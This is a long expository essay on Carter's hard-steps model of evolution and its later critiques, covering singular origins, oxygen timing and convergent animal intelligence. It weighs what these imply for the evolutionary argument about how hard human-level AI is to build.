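The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which gives these results:

| Time left (billion years) | Number of hard steps that fits best |
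|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 3.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 5 |

The first row is close to Carter's original case. Shulman and Bostrom give his upper bound as three hard steps, but Carter's 1983 paper puts the number at one or two and describes higher numbers as rapidly harder to reconcile with the evidence. If we arrived halfway through the window, the chance of arriving at least that early is 1/2 with one hard step, 1/4 with two and 1/8 with three.

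This result surprised Carter, who had expected dozens of hard steps because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances towards us. He considered two explanations. The time available for intelligence to evolve may be much shorter than the Sun's fuel supply suggests, because some change in climate would have ended it early. Or most of the apparent advances may have been unnecessary, and civilisation could have arisen by other routes, for instance among animals that lay eggs. He preferred the second explanation.

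Later research supported the first. The Sun grows hotter as it ages, and it will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it runs out of hydrogen. In 2007, using an estimate that the Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, Carter raised his estimate of the number of hard steps to between four and eight, and favoured five or six. Watson (2008) used about the same remaining time and put the number below ten, with a best guess of four.

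The estimate has since changed again. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog, cites a study estimating that life on Earth has 1.75 to 3.25 billion years left, and concludes that there were only one or two hard steps. Complex life may have less time than microbes. According to *great filter hard step math explained intuitively*, the Earth could stay habitable for large, complex organisms for anywhere from a few hundred million to several billion years. If 300 million years are left, the best fit would be 15 hard steps.

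The estimated number of hard steps also depends on when the window opened. Large animals need oxygen, and the air may have held enough of it only for about the last billion years. If the window opened then and closes a billion years from now, we arrived halfway through it, and the best fit is a single hard step. Carter considered this but thought it more plausible that living things produced the oxygen, which would make the wait for it part of evolution rather than an outside delay.

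Even if we knew the window exactly, one arrival date would not determine n precisely. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The formula gives the same figure for a window of 5.5 billion years, since 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 and 0.8^7 ≈ 0.21. (With 4.5 billion years elapsed, it gives 22%.) Shulman and Bostrom take the timing to suggest fewer than eight hard steps, but an outcome with a 21% chance is weak evidence against seven. On the same figures, the chance does not fall below 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, until there are 14 steps.

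The timing is also poor evidence against a single hard step. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (Simpson, 2016) likewise assumes that we arrived 80% of the way through the window. With n hard steps, the probability density for arriving at that point is proportional to n × 0.8^(n−1), which is 1 for one step, 2.05 for five, 1.3 for ten and 0.0009 for fifty. Five steps therefore fit only about twice as well as one. When Simpson applied a standard test that penalises a model for having an adjustable number of steps, the test slightly favoured the one-step model. But the timing is strong evidence against fifty hard steps, and a hundred would leave only about 54 million years at the end of a 5.5-billion-year window.

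### Hard steps since the first brains

The evolutionary argument depends less on the total number of hard steps than on how many occurred during the evolution of brains. Shulman and Bostrom use the model to set an upper limit on how many hard steps could have occurred in any given period.

Suppose there were five hard steps, the last of which was the arrival of human-level intelligence. The dates of the other four are then spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. If nervous systems are about 600 million years old, each of the four has a 13% chance of having happened since they appeared. The chance that at most one did is about 91%, in which case there were at most two hard steps since the first nervous systems, including the last.

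Our line split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Each of the four earlier steps has about a 1 in 750 chance of falling in a period that short, so the chance that any of them did is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the split.

This is good news for AI if the worry was that the human brain depends on hundreds of separate improbable inventions, but it is much less reassuring if the worry is about a single one. As with the locks, we can't tell how difficult a single hard step was from when it happened, so the last step to human intelligence could have been extraordinarily lucky. Carter suggested "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as one of his possible hard steps.

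*Hope For A Lumpy Filter* gives a more optimistic answer, with no hard steps in the last half billion years. If so, evolution got from early animals to human brains by easy steps alone. But our date of arrival doesn't establish that the last hard step came long before humans. It is also compatible with Carter's suggestion that the last hard step was the one that produced humans.

### Dead ends and catastrophes

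The model assumes that a hard step remains possible on a planet until it happens. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which that chance can be lost. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that only one early design in a million can develop into a human-level brain. Whichever design appears first spreads everywhere and prevents a better one from evolving. Intelligence would then be a million times rarer, but it would arise no later on the planets that got the right design. We can't detect this kind of luck from the dates in our history, and it could have occurred at the steps that matter most for AI. Engineers may run into dead ends too, though they are better able to abandon a design and start again.

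The model also assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent. But an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that carry an innovation, and evolution would have to produce it again. Suppose that such catastrophes happen every 100 million years on average, and that each one undoes all the hard steps taken since the first animals. A successful series of steps has to fit between two catastrophes, so the typical interval between catastrophes, rather than the length of the habitable window, determines how long each hard step in the series takes. That is about 100 million years on average, however hard the step was. Half a billion years of animal evolution could then contain five hard steps instead of one or two.

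Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include catastrophes and dead ends. In the extended model, hard steps can occur quickly or in clusters, so earlier estimates of their number may be too low. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the steps should also come faster towards the present. The growth in biological complexity over the last 500 million years could therefore include hard steps that earlier researchers missed.

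Shulman and Bostrom accept that resets would make the model undercount hard steps, but think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe. With n hard steps to complete, the chance of success grows as the nth power of the time available, so we should expect to find ourselves after an unusually long quiet period, or after disasters that our ancestors happened to survive. This makes the true rate of catastrophe hard to estimate from our own past, which cannot include one that destroyed the line that led to us. The limit on hard steps since the first nervous systems is therefore less secure than the model alone suggests. The limit since the split from chimpanzees is safer, because catastrophes would have to be extremely frequent for several hard steps to fit into 6 million years.

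### Slow but reliable evolution

Carter could see no reason for a long delay if intelligence evolves reliably, so he rejected the idea that it does. Simpson's explanation was that evolution may be slow without being improbable, much as planets take a long time to form but form around many stars. He also dropped the assumption that all planets stay habitable for similar lengths of time. If most are habitable only briefly, as Mars seems to have been, observers will find themselves on the ones that stay habitable unusually long.

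In his simplest model, intelligence always takes 4 billion years, and the number of planets with a window of length t falls as t^−α once t is above 4 billion years. The average window that observers find is then

4 billion years × (α − 1)/(α − 2)

With α = 6, this is 5 billion years, Simpson's figure for the Earth. Observers would typically arrive late even though intelligence evolved on every planet that lasted long enough.

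Simpson suggested that the growth of body size determined how long we took to evolve. Getting from a microbe to an animal our size took an increase in mass of more than 16 orders of magnitude. He fitted the fossil record with a model in which the largest organism doubles in mass every 55 million years, and at that rate the increase takes about 3 billion years. But he also reported that the ancestors of the blue whale grew a thousandfold in 50 million years. At that rate, the whole increase would take under 300 million years. So large bodies can evolve much faster than they did, and something else may have caused the delay.

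Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* gives another reason to keep hard steps, in reply to a proposal that changes in the Earth's environment set the timetable for evolution. The major changes in life's history seem roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps are about as long as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict this match, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because estimates of the time left range from under 1 billion years to over 3 billion, and the length of the gaps depends on which changes count as major.

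A survey of habitable planets could help to decide between these explanations. With α = 6, only 1 in 32 of the planets that stay habitable for 4 billion years would stay habitable for 8 billion. But Shulman and Bostrom note that stars somewhat lighter than the Sun are more common and may keep their planets habitable for billions of years longer, so long windows might not be as rare as this. Long-lived planets would also be a problem for a model with five hard steps. The chance of success in that model grows as T^5, so a planet with twice the Earth's window would be 32 times as likely to produce observers, and we should be surprised not to live on one.

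## Is an evolutionary event that happened only once improbable?

The dates of the hard steps can't show how improbable each one was, or even which events they were. Writers who try to identify them usually look for innovations that seem to have evolved only once, which biologists call evolutionary singularities. (The term is unrelated to the "technological singularity".) Longrich used the same clue to argue that we are a fluke.

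The inference is that an evolutionary event is probable if it happened many times and improbable if it happened once. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 separate times, so the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". Photosynthesis that produces oxygen seems to have evolved once, in microbes called cyanobacteria, and an article in The Scientist calls it an "improbable pathway" without which we would not be here.

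We could have existed whether an essential innovation arose once or several times, so the number of times it arose is evidence of how probable it was, as it is for echolocation.

### How much a single origin can show

Suppose that an innovation occurs at random, and let λ be the number of times we should expect it to occur in the time available. Given that it occurred at least once, the probability that it occurred exactly once is

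λ / (e^λ − 1)

| Expected number of origins (λ) | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 10^−1000 | Almost exactly 100% |

A single origin is therefore strong evidence that an innovation isn't as easy to evolve as eyes. But it favours the most extreme fluke over an innovation with λ = 1 by a factor of only 1.7, and the latter has a 63% chance of evolving at least once. As with the locks, we can't tell from a single origin whether a step was moderately or astronomically difficult.

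Even this modest result rests on the assumptions that each origin is independent of the others and that we would know about every origin that took place.

### Barrow and Tipler's criteria

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed three criteria for a hard step in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986):

- It must be unique, having occurred only once in the history of life.
- It must be polygenic, meaning that several genes code for it.
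- It must be essential for the existence of an intelligent species.

They added the second criterion because a trait can look unique after every lineage but one has lost it. They reasoned that a trait built from many genes would leave traces in the descendants of lineages that lost it. But a lineage that died out completely has no living descendants whose genes could be examined, however many genes the trait required.

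Barrow and Tipler listed ten hard steps, and later writers drew up their own lists. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) compared these lists in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The five most common candidates were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells (those with a nucleus, such as our own), animals and humans. Each corresponds to a single clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). If complex cells had evolved twice and both lines had survived, biologists would find two separate clades of organisms with complex cells.

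The five are also roughly evenly spaced, as the hard-steps model predicts. The gaps between them average about 840 million years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues, who criticize the model, accept that this spacing makes it more plausible.

Whether animals belong on the list depends on how one describes them. Many lineages evolved bodies made of many cells, and at least four living groups besides animals have bodies of comparable complexity. Those who call animals a singularity point to a narrower trait, the ability of animal cells to swallow other cells, which cell walls prevent in plants and mushrooms. As with the shuffled cards, any event is unique if described in enough detail, so the case for a hard step here depends on whether intelligence needed cells that can swallow others.

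### Vermeij's comparison

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested whether innovations that seem to have evolved only once really did. He noted that if most innovations arose more than once, the history of life would be much more predictable than claims of uniqueness imply. He compared 23 innovations that biologists thought unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science lists the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language among the 23, and eyes, ears and venom injection among the 55.

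He found that the supposedly unique innovations were disproportionately ancient. Most are more than half a billion years old, with human language as an exception, while many of the repeated ones came much later. This age difference is hard to explain if innovations are unique only because they are difficult, but it makes sense if evidence of repeats disappears with time.

Evidence that an innovation evolved more than once can disappear when whole lineages die out. Mills and colleagues describe Vermeij's study of groups of species that had each fairly recently evolved an innovation known to have arisen repeatedly, such as the labral tooth, which marine snails use in predation. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50–75% contained five species or fewer. A group that small can easily vanish without leaving a recognisable trace. Genetic evidence can also disappear. If two closely related lineages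 evolved the same innovation independently, later mutations may overwrite the differences that would have shown two origins.

The age pattern has other possible explanations. Every living thing inherited the genetic code, so no lineage without one is left to evolve it again, while many animals have no venom and could still evolve it. Innovations near the root of the tree of life will therefore tend to look unique even if no evidence has been lost. Repetition may also depend on how recently lineages shared an ancestor. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* discusses Vermeij's result alongside work by Conte and colleagues, who found that lineages repeat an adaptation through the same genetic processes less often the longer ago they separated. The two studies looked at different kinds of repetition, so they may not conflict.

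Vermeij's later work on molluscs suggests that some early uniqueness is real. He told Watry, who reported on the study for the University of California, Davis, that "in the earliest stages, events are unique", and that things then repeat over and over. He attributes the later repetition partly to other organisms, which together change the environment in ways that make more adaptations possible. If so, early innovations could be rare because conditions didn't yet favour them, rather than because they were intrinsically improbable.

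According to *Life, the Remake*, UC Davis' report on the 2006 study, Vermeij thinks that photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even human language would evolve again, though at different times and in somewhat different forms. His comparison shows that an ancient innovation can look unique without being so, but it doesn't establish that any particular one of the 23 evolved twice, let alone that it would evolve again.

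Language is his recent exception. The first species on a planet to have language will be the only one at first, even if others would develop it within a few million years. So the fact that only humans have it adds almost nothing to what we already know from when humans appeared.

### An amoeba that acquired photosynthesis

Mills and colleagues extend Vermeij's argument to the five usual candidates. Their best example of lost evidence is the origin of plastids, the structures where plant and algal cells carry out photosynthesis. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants and many algae took in a cyanobacterium, which evolved into the first plastid. Biologists widely believed that plastids had evolved only once.

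Then biologists recognised that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had done much the same thing. It acquired its photosynthetic structures from a different line of cyanobacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago. Some of the bacterial genes have since moved into the amoeba's nucleus, and the proteins they code for are imported into the structures. Because protein import is a hallmark of a true organelle, some biologists count the structures as new plastids.

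Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, while the older lineage has more than 19,000 microbial species and over 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had evolved and died out more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as evidence of a second origin of plastids. If it had left no fossils, we would have no evidence of it.

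This removes one event from the list of possible singularities and suggests how others could be wrongly included. But the acquisition of plastids is not among the five candidates, and *Paulinella* was already a complex cell when it acquired them. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from between 2.5 and 0.54 billion years ago might come from separate mergers of simple cells that each produced something like a complex cell. The fossils are too hard to classify to show whether this happened.

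Origins of life that left no living descendants could greatly change the result of the earlier formula. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life could have begun at least ten times, with only one line surviving to the present. Suppose we should expect ten origins, and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving living descendants. The expected number of surviving lines is then one, so we use the table's λ = 1 row instead of λ = 10. The chance of finding exactly one surviving line, given that there is at least one, is 58%, compared with 0.05% if every line survived.

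### Incumbents and ladders

Even if the record were complete, the first origin of an innovation might have prevented later ones. The lineage that evolves it first can occupy the available habitat and outcompete later arrivals before they establish themselves. Ecologists call this a priority effect.

Mills and colleagues illustrate it with phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy for growth. Bacteria evolved phototrophy at least twice, once with the pigment retinal and once with chlorophyll. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff modelled the two systems and found that one makes better use of each unit of light and the other of each unit of protein. Neither can take over the whole habitat, so both survive, but each keeps out newcomers that work the same way. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* concludes that evolutionary origins in general are not independent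 events. It suggests that the origins of life and complex cells may also have been fairly probable, with the first success preventing a second.

The example shows that phototrophy itself was probably not a hard step. It is weaker evidence about oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which arose within only one of the two systems. Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson speculated that the first cyanobacteria outcompeted other potential oxygen producers "before they had time to get the biochemistry right", but nobody has found these competitors. Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle criticized this kind of explanation for complex cells. They thought it quite possible that several near-relatives of complex cells existed and died out, but called the idea that our lineage drove them to extinction "ecologically naive".

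An innovation can also destroy the conditions in which it arose while its descendants survive. William Bains and Dirk Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder", one of four models of how innovations arise that they considered in *The Cosmic Zoo* (2016). The origin of life is the clearest case. Life began when the air had no free oxygen, and its descendants later added oxygen to it, which would interfere today with the chemistry that gave rise to life.

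If the first origin always prevents a second, the chance of seeing exactly one origin, given at least one, is 100% for every value of λ. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the singularity is no evidence for or against a hard step. Mills and colleagues say that all five candidates might seem unique because of lost evidence, incumbents or changes in the environment. If they are right, the hard-steps model loses an important source of support, but the steps could still have been hard. Incumbents can explain why an easy innovation didn't happen twice, but not why it took billions of years to happen once.

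### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could think of no reason for a long delay before humans evolved, but Mills and colleagues offer several from geology. They argue that the early Earth was unsuitable for humans and for some of the organisms that had to precede them, so neither could evolve until the environment changed.

Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when it began to accumulate in the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen then stayed well below modern levels for more than a billion years. Estimates for this period usually start at 1–10% of today's level, though some are lower. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 420 to 400 million years ago.

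| Candidate step | Oxygen required (share of today's level) | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Industry that burns fuel | About 88% | At around the same time |

By these figures, the air had too little oxygen for complex cells during the first 52% of the Earth's history, and too little for humans during the first 91%. The figure for humans is based on the air at the highest permanent settlements, and an intelligent species with a different body might need less oxygen.

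This has a large effect on Carter's reasoning, because fast evolution is no longer out of the question. In the earlier example, where intelligence took 100 million years on average, a delay of 4 billion years was all but impossible. If the air was the only obstacle, the relevant delay is 400 million years, and the chance of a delay at least that long is e^−4, or about 2%. With an average of 200 million years, it is about 14%.

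If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago, we also no longer seem to have evolved late in it. Mills and colleagues expect the biosphere to last another 0.5 to 1.5 billion years, so we would have arrived between about a fifth and just under half of the way through the window.

The other candidates fit less well. Oxygen may have been high enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record, in which case something else delayed them. One possibility is that low oxygen held back the first animals instead of helping them. In experiments on snowflake yeast, which grows in clusters of cells, the clusters became much larger without oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. But the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could drive water past their cells. Yeast has no flagella, so it is unclear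 whether the result applies to animals' ancestors.

Oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest candidates, the origin of life and photosynthesis, because there was none before photosynthesis produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest that life had to wait for oceans to form and for the heaviest meteorite impacts to end. The first possible traces of life date from 200 to 800 million years after the Earth became habitable, depending on when that was. They suggest that photosynthesis may have been delayed because the sea was too hot. Some evidence puts the sea above 70°C, around the upper limit for cyanobacteria today, but many climate models give 40°C or less.

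### Are the two clocks independent?

Mills and colleagues also challenge Carter's assumption that the speed of evolution is independent of the Sun's lifetime. They argue that evolution had no intrinsic speed, because conditions on Earth determined its timing. Carter's "expected time" would then depend on the Earth's chemistry and geology as much as on the difficulty of any biological step.

This weakens Carter's argument for hard steps, but it doesn't fully explain why the Earth's timetable roughly matches the Sun's. The slow changes that may have controlled oxygen, such as the cooling of the Earth's interior, don't depend on the Sun's lifetime either. We could ask Carter's question again, this time about why the air took a time comparable to the Sun's lifetime to become breathable, rather than a hundredth or a hundred times as long. If most planets take far too long, intelligence is rare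 after all. Mills and colleagues recognise this possibility and call such changes "geologic" hard steps.

Some researchers give reasons to think that the oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere was not improbable. Once photosynthesis existed, oxygen production may have overwhelmed the gases that consumed it within about 100,000 years, or it may have taken hundreds of millions of years. On either account, the Great Oxidation Event needed only time. Some models also produce the later rises in oxygen from the ordinary cycling of elements on Earth, without a special trigger. But on a planet with a different mass, composition or orbit, oxygen might build up faster, or so slowly that life ends first, or never.

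The argument also depends on photosynthesis having been easy to evolve. If it was a hard step, oxygen took so long to appear partly because photosynthesis was unlikely to evolve. An easy origin is possible, since the evidence of other origins could have been lost or established organisms could have prevented them, but this doesn't make an easy origin likely.

### Tests

Mills and colleagues present a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, though they "do not claim to have successfully falsified" that model or say that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. They want closer biological study of whether the candidate steps really happened only once and, if so, whether difficulty or competition was the cause. They also want researchers to work out the oxygen, temperature, acidity and other conditions that each step required, and when the Earth first met them. An innovation that appeared soon after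 its conditions were in place would support their view, while a long unexplained gap would count against it.

Other planets could provide a stronger test, because their atmospheres may reveal how far life has got:

- If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare on Earth-like planets.
- If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis or oxygenation is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, and few or none should have oxygen-rich air.
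- If no step is hard, planets should show all the stages of the Earth's history, with age perhaps determining the stage, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough.

Only the search for alien technology gives direct evidence about the steps from animals to intelligence. Searches so far have covered very little of the necessary sky and signal types, so finding nothing is weak evidence that those steps are hard.

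### Two steps that might be hard by their nature

Not everyone accepts that singularities can be explained without assuming they were improbable. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* calls some once-only innovations "Black Swan events" and attributes their rarity to the number of factors they required. But requiring many factors doesn't by itself make an innovation improbable, since organisms might acquire the factors one at a time and keep each for some other use. To show that an innovation was improbable, one has to explain why organisms couldn't have acquired the factors this way.

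Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) attempt such an explanation in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They discuss Mills and colleagues' alternative but argue that two intrinsically difficult transitions, the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language, dominate the path to a technological society. They point out that neither Hanson's nine steps nor the five usual candidates explicitly include both. Carter's original suggestions came closer, since he named the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

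Prokopenko and colleagues argue that these transitions are difficult because a code is useless without something to read it. The genetic code, for example, maps sequences of DNA to the amino acids that make up proteins. Cells read it with molecular machinery, and the instructions for building that machinery are written in the same code. They define an "algorithmic bottleneck" as a transition with three features: symbols that stand for functions, an interpreter that carries out those functions, and a loop in which the symbols help to specify or maintain the interpreter. All three features have to arise together.

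They express the loop with two equations. Let C be the code and I its interpreter. The code specifies the interpreter, and the organism that the interpreter helps to build preserves and reproduces the code:

I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Evolution gets through the bottleneck when it reaches a stable pair that satisfies both equations, so that C = g(f(C)). Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point because applying f and then g to C gives C again.

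Having a fixed point doesn't make a system hard to evolve. If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display always settles at about 0.739, a fixed point of the cosine. The argument for difficulty also depends on the claim that the bottleneck behaves like a saddle. A ball rolling along the crest of a ridge towards a dip will reach the dip only if it stays on the crest, and a slight push sideways sends it down the slope. Similarly, Prokopenko and colleagues propose that only a narrow set of evolutionary paths leads to a working code and interpreter, and that small disturbances divert the rest into stable but stagnant forms of life.

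For language, they emphasise that human speech can refer to absent or imaginary things, uses arbitrary symbols and can place phrases inside phrases without limit. They also cite Andrew Barron and colleagues' suggestion that the capacity for reflection makes symbolic language efficient to use, and that language then makes new kinds of reflection possible. This loop is similar to the one in a cell but looser, because a child can learn a language from adults who already speak it, and sentences don't contain instructions for building a brain.

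Both transitions are on Vermeij's list of 23 unique innovations, and he expects that language, at least, would evolve again. Prokopenko and colleagues' argument has the advantage of not depending on a count of origins. They give a structural reason why the transitions would be difficult, which could hold even if all evidence of other attempts has vanished.

They call this a conjecture themselves. Their game-theoretic analysis supports the claim that such systems *may* have saddle-type equilibria, but it doesn't show that early cells or early humans faced one. Estimating the probability of success would require knowing not only how narrow the path was, but also how many populations tried, how often disturbances pushed them off course and whether they could try again.

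Selection could have improved a code and its interpreter together, as in Dawkins's program, if a crude interpreter that often misread a crude code still helped its owner survive. It couldn't have done so if nothing worked until everything matched, which is what the definition of a bottleneck assumes. Chemists and those who study how language began would have to determine whether this was actually true of the genetic code and language.

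## What do intelligent animals outside the human line show?

Even if language was a bottleneck, evolution first had to produce brains capable of it. We can't tell from our own ancestors how hard that was, because they had to succeed for us to be here. But we could exist even if crows and octopuses had never become clever, so their abilities do give us some evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

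### How echolocation works as evidence

Echolocation is a trait of this kind. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, finding it on Earth favours the hypothesis that it occurs on all planets with observers like us, rather than on 1% of them, by a factor of 100.

The factor is 100 because the alternative is that 1% of the planets have echolocation. If the alternative were half of the planets, the factor would be only 2. So one sighting is strong evidence that a trait isn't very rare, but weak evidence of how common it is.

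The percentages also cover only planets with observers. Suppose that echolocation and human-level intelligence both need a large moon, and that almost no planet has one. Echolocation could then be common on planets with observers and almost unknown elsewhere, and we could not learn this from finding bats on Earth. The problem is worse for clever animals, because they probably need much of what our ancestors needed.

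### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Moravec was confident in machine intelligence partly because of convergent evolution, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom date the last ancestor humans shared with each of three groups of intelligent animals. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023), a review of fossil and behavioural research, estimates when each group's brains became complex.

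| Group | Last common ancestor with humans | When its brains became elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Partly before and partly after the extinction of the dinosaurs |
| Crows | About 300 million years ago | Probably within the last 15 million years |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | From about 30 million years ago |

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that was also an ancestor of earthworms. Shulman and Bostrom say it had an extremely primitive nervous system, and Mussini thinks it plausibly had no brain.

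Its descendants nevertheless developed similar abilities. Octopuses navigate by memory and solve puzzles, and one species carries a shelter around for later use. Cuttlefish, their relatives, can pass up food in front of them to wait for something better. New Caledonian crows make hooked probes from twigs and leaves and learn from one another how to make them. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants have exceptional memories, do well on number tests and break off branches to swat flies. According to Mussini, crows broadly match apes in physical and social reasoning, though the evidence that crows or elephants solve problems by insight is tentative.

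Fossil skulls suggest that brains grew relative to body size in the lineages of dolphins and elephants. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size, so an average mammal scores 1. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos scored about 0.47, while dolphins score 4 to 5. An early relative of elephants scored about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the figure for modern elephants. EQ is an imperfect guide to intelligence, and researchers can't apply it to octopuses.

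Mussini counts at least eight origins of social, tool-using intelligence in roughly the last 100 million years. They occurred in octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys, and New World monkeys. Apes are our own group, so that origin isn't independent evidence. Monkeys are close enough relatives to have inherited much of what made apes intelligent, so the other five origins are more informative.

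### Luck that the animals share with us

Intelligent animals outside the human line rule out some ways clever brains could be hard to evolve, but not others. Three invented hypotheses about planets with animals illustrate the difference.

| Hypothesis | Chance that a planet with observers has clever animals outside their line |
|---|---|
| Easy: clever brains evolve repeatedly on nearly every planet | Nearly 100% |
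| Separate luck: each of 1,000 lineages has a one-in-a-million chance | About 0.1% |
| Shared luck: one planet in a million has an essential ingredient, and clever brains then evolve repeatedly | Nearly 100% |

The evidence from animals on Earth favours the easy hypothesis over separate luck by a factor of about 1,000. It doesn't help us choose between the easy hypothesis and shared luck, even though clever brains would be a million times rarer under shared luck.

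Shulman and Bostrom suggest several forms that shared luck could take. The laws of physics, the layout of the solar system or the Earth's geology might be unusually favourable. Nervous systems, which they say evolved only once, might have needed extraordinary luck. The worm-like ancestor might also have had some inconspicuous feature that made intelligence easier to evolve later. Eyes are a precedent for this last possibility. People, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and regulatory genes such as PAX6, which their common ancestor already had.

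Differences between brains rule out some of these possibilities. Birds and mammals have brains with the same three-part layout, but the ancestor they share with octopuses lacked it, so the layout can't be an inherited advantage common to all three. That ancestor could still have passed on nerve cells that worked well in large networks. Comparing its descendants wouldn't show how unlikely such cells were to evolve, because they would all have inherited the same kind of cells.

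Intelligent animals outside the human line show that evolution could get from a simple nervous system to a crow's or an octopus's brain without separate extraordinary luck in each line. Shulman and Bostrom consider this significant for AI if, as seems plausible, most of the innovations that matter to its designers came after the first nervous systems.

### Did one extinction make them all possible?

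Many of these lineages developed large brains in the same era, which suggests they shared another kind of luck. About 66 million years ago, a mass extinction killed all the dinosaurs except birds. If dinosaurs had been keeping other animals in ways of life where large brains gave little advantage, then a single chance event may have allowed intelligence to evolve in elephants, crows and people.

The fossils that Mussini reviews don't fit a simple account in which the extinction triggered intelligence. Mammals' bodies grew rapidly after the extinction, but widespread growth in brain size relative to body size sped up only about 10 million years later. Whales' brains expanded about 35 million years ago, and those of the group that includes dolphins expanded again 15 to 20 million years ago. The evidence from birds is more mixed. The large group that includes crows and parrots shifted towards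 bigger brains soon after the extinction, but reached its present extremes much later. Octopuses probably owe part of their intelligence to pressure from predatory fish that began before the extinction.

Mussini concludes that the extinction doesn't explain the rise of intelligence. The delay is good evidence against an immediate effect, but the extinction could have created opportunities that animals evolved to use only tens of millions of years later. Mussini agrees that mammals grew large after the loss of their dinosaur predators and competitors, and elephants might never have evolved otherwise. The dinosaurs don't seem to have been on their way to intelligence either. The brainiest of them, the troodontids, had brains about as large for their bodies as those of chickens and ostriches, and their relative brain size showed no sustained upward trend before the extinction.

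Mussini's own explanation needs no trigger. If relative brain size drifts up and down at random but can't fall below zero, the largest values will tend to rise over time. More lineages mean more chances of an extreme value, and Mussini argues that the number of lineages has grown exponentially. Palaeontologists dispute this, partly because younger rocks may preserve a fuller record. Mussini also uses a curve on which the highest EQ rises ever faster, but it includes three species of *Homo*. Our existence guaranteed a high value in that lineage, so those points are poor evidence of a general trend.

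If the extinction was necessary, fewer planets will produce human-level intelligence, but an engineer doesn't need an extinction to build a machine.

### From clever animals to people

None of these animals has human-level intelligence. People keep improving on earlier generations' inventions, with no apparent limit. New Caledonian crows may also have improved their tools in steps, but apparently not in this open-ended way. Mussini lists language, religion and representational art as unknown outside our species. Neanderthals used fire, made tools from several parts and produced ornaments, but they were too closely related to us to count as a separate origin.

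Crows and octopuses may also have become clever in a way that can't lead much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs that beat people but use methods that don't adapt easily to other tasks. If a crow's brain is like that, its evolution is weak evidence about how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence.

Mussini argues from timing that the last stretch, from clever, social tool users to humans, was not hard. Such animals had existed for at most about 100 million years when humans appeared, out of a possible 1,300 million. If a single hard step separated them from us, it would have been about equally likely to happen at any time in those 1,300 million years, so the chance that it would happen in the first 100 million is about 8%. An easy step would almost certainly have happened that early. The timing is therefore moderate evidence against a hard step. The evidence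 is weaker if complex life has only 300 million years left, because the chance rises to 25%. The timing is not evidence at all if the step had to happen quickly or never, for example because the first successful design shuts out all others.

The timing argument requires animal intelligence to have evolved recently. Charles Lineweaver treated octopuses as a counterexample because their line separated from ours nearly 600 million years ago and still hasn't produced a technological species. Mussini replies that octopus intelligence evolved long after that split. The earliest relatives of octopuses probably had a simple ring-shaped brain like that of the living nautilus.

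As with language, the lack of another species as intelligent as we are is very weak evidence that the last stretch was hard. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have occupied the role of dominant tool user and wiped out their closest rivals, so we might have no equals even if the last stretch was easy. Suppose a new lineage would reach human-level intelligence every 10 million years on average, and the first to do so prevents any others after 100,000 years. The chance of a second lineage arriving in time is then only about 1%.

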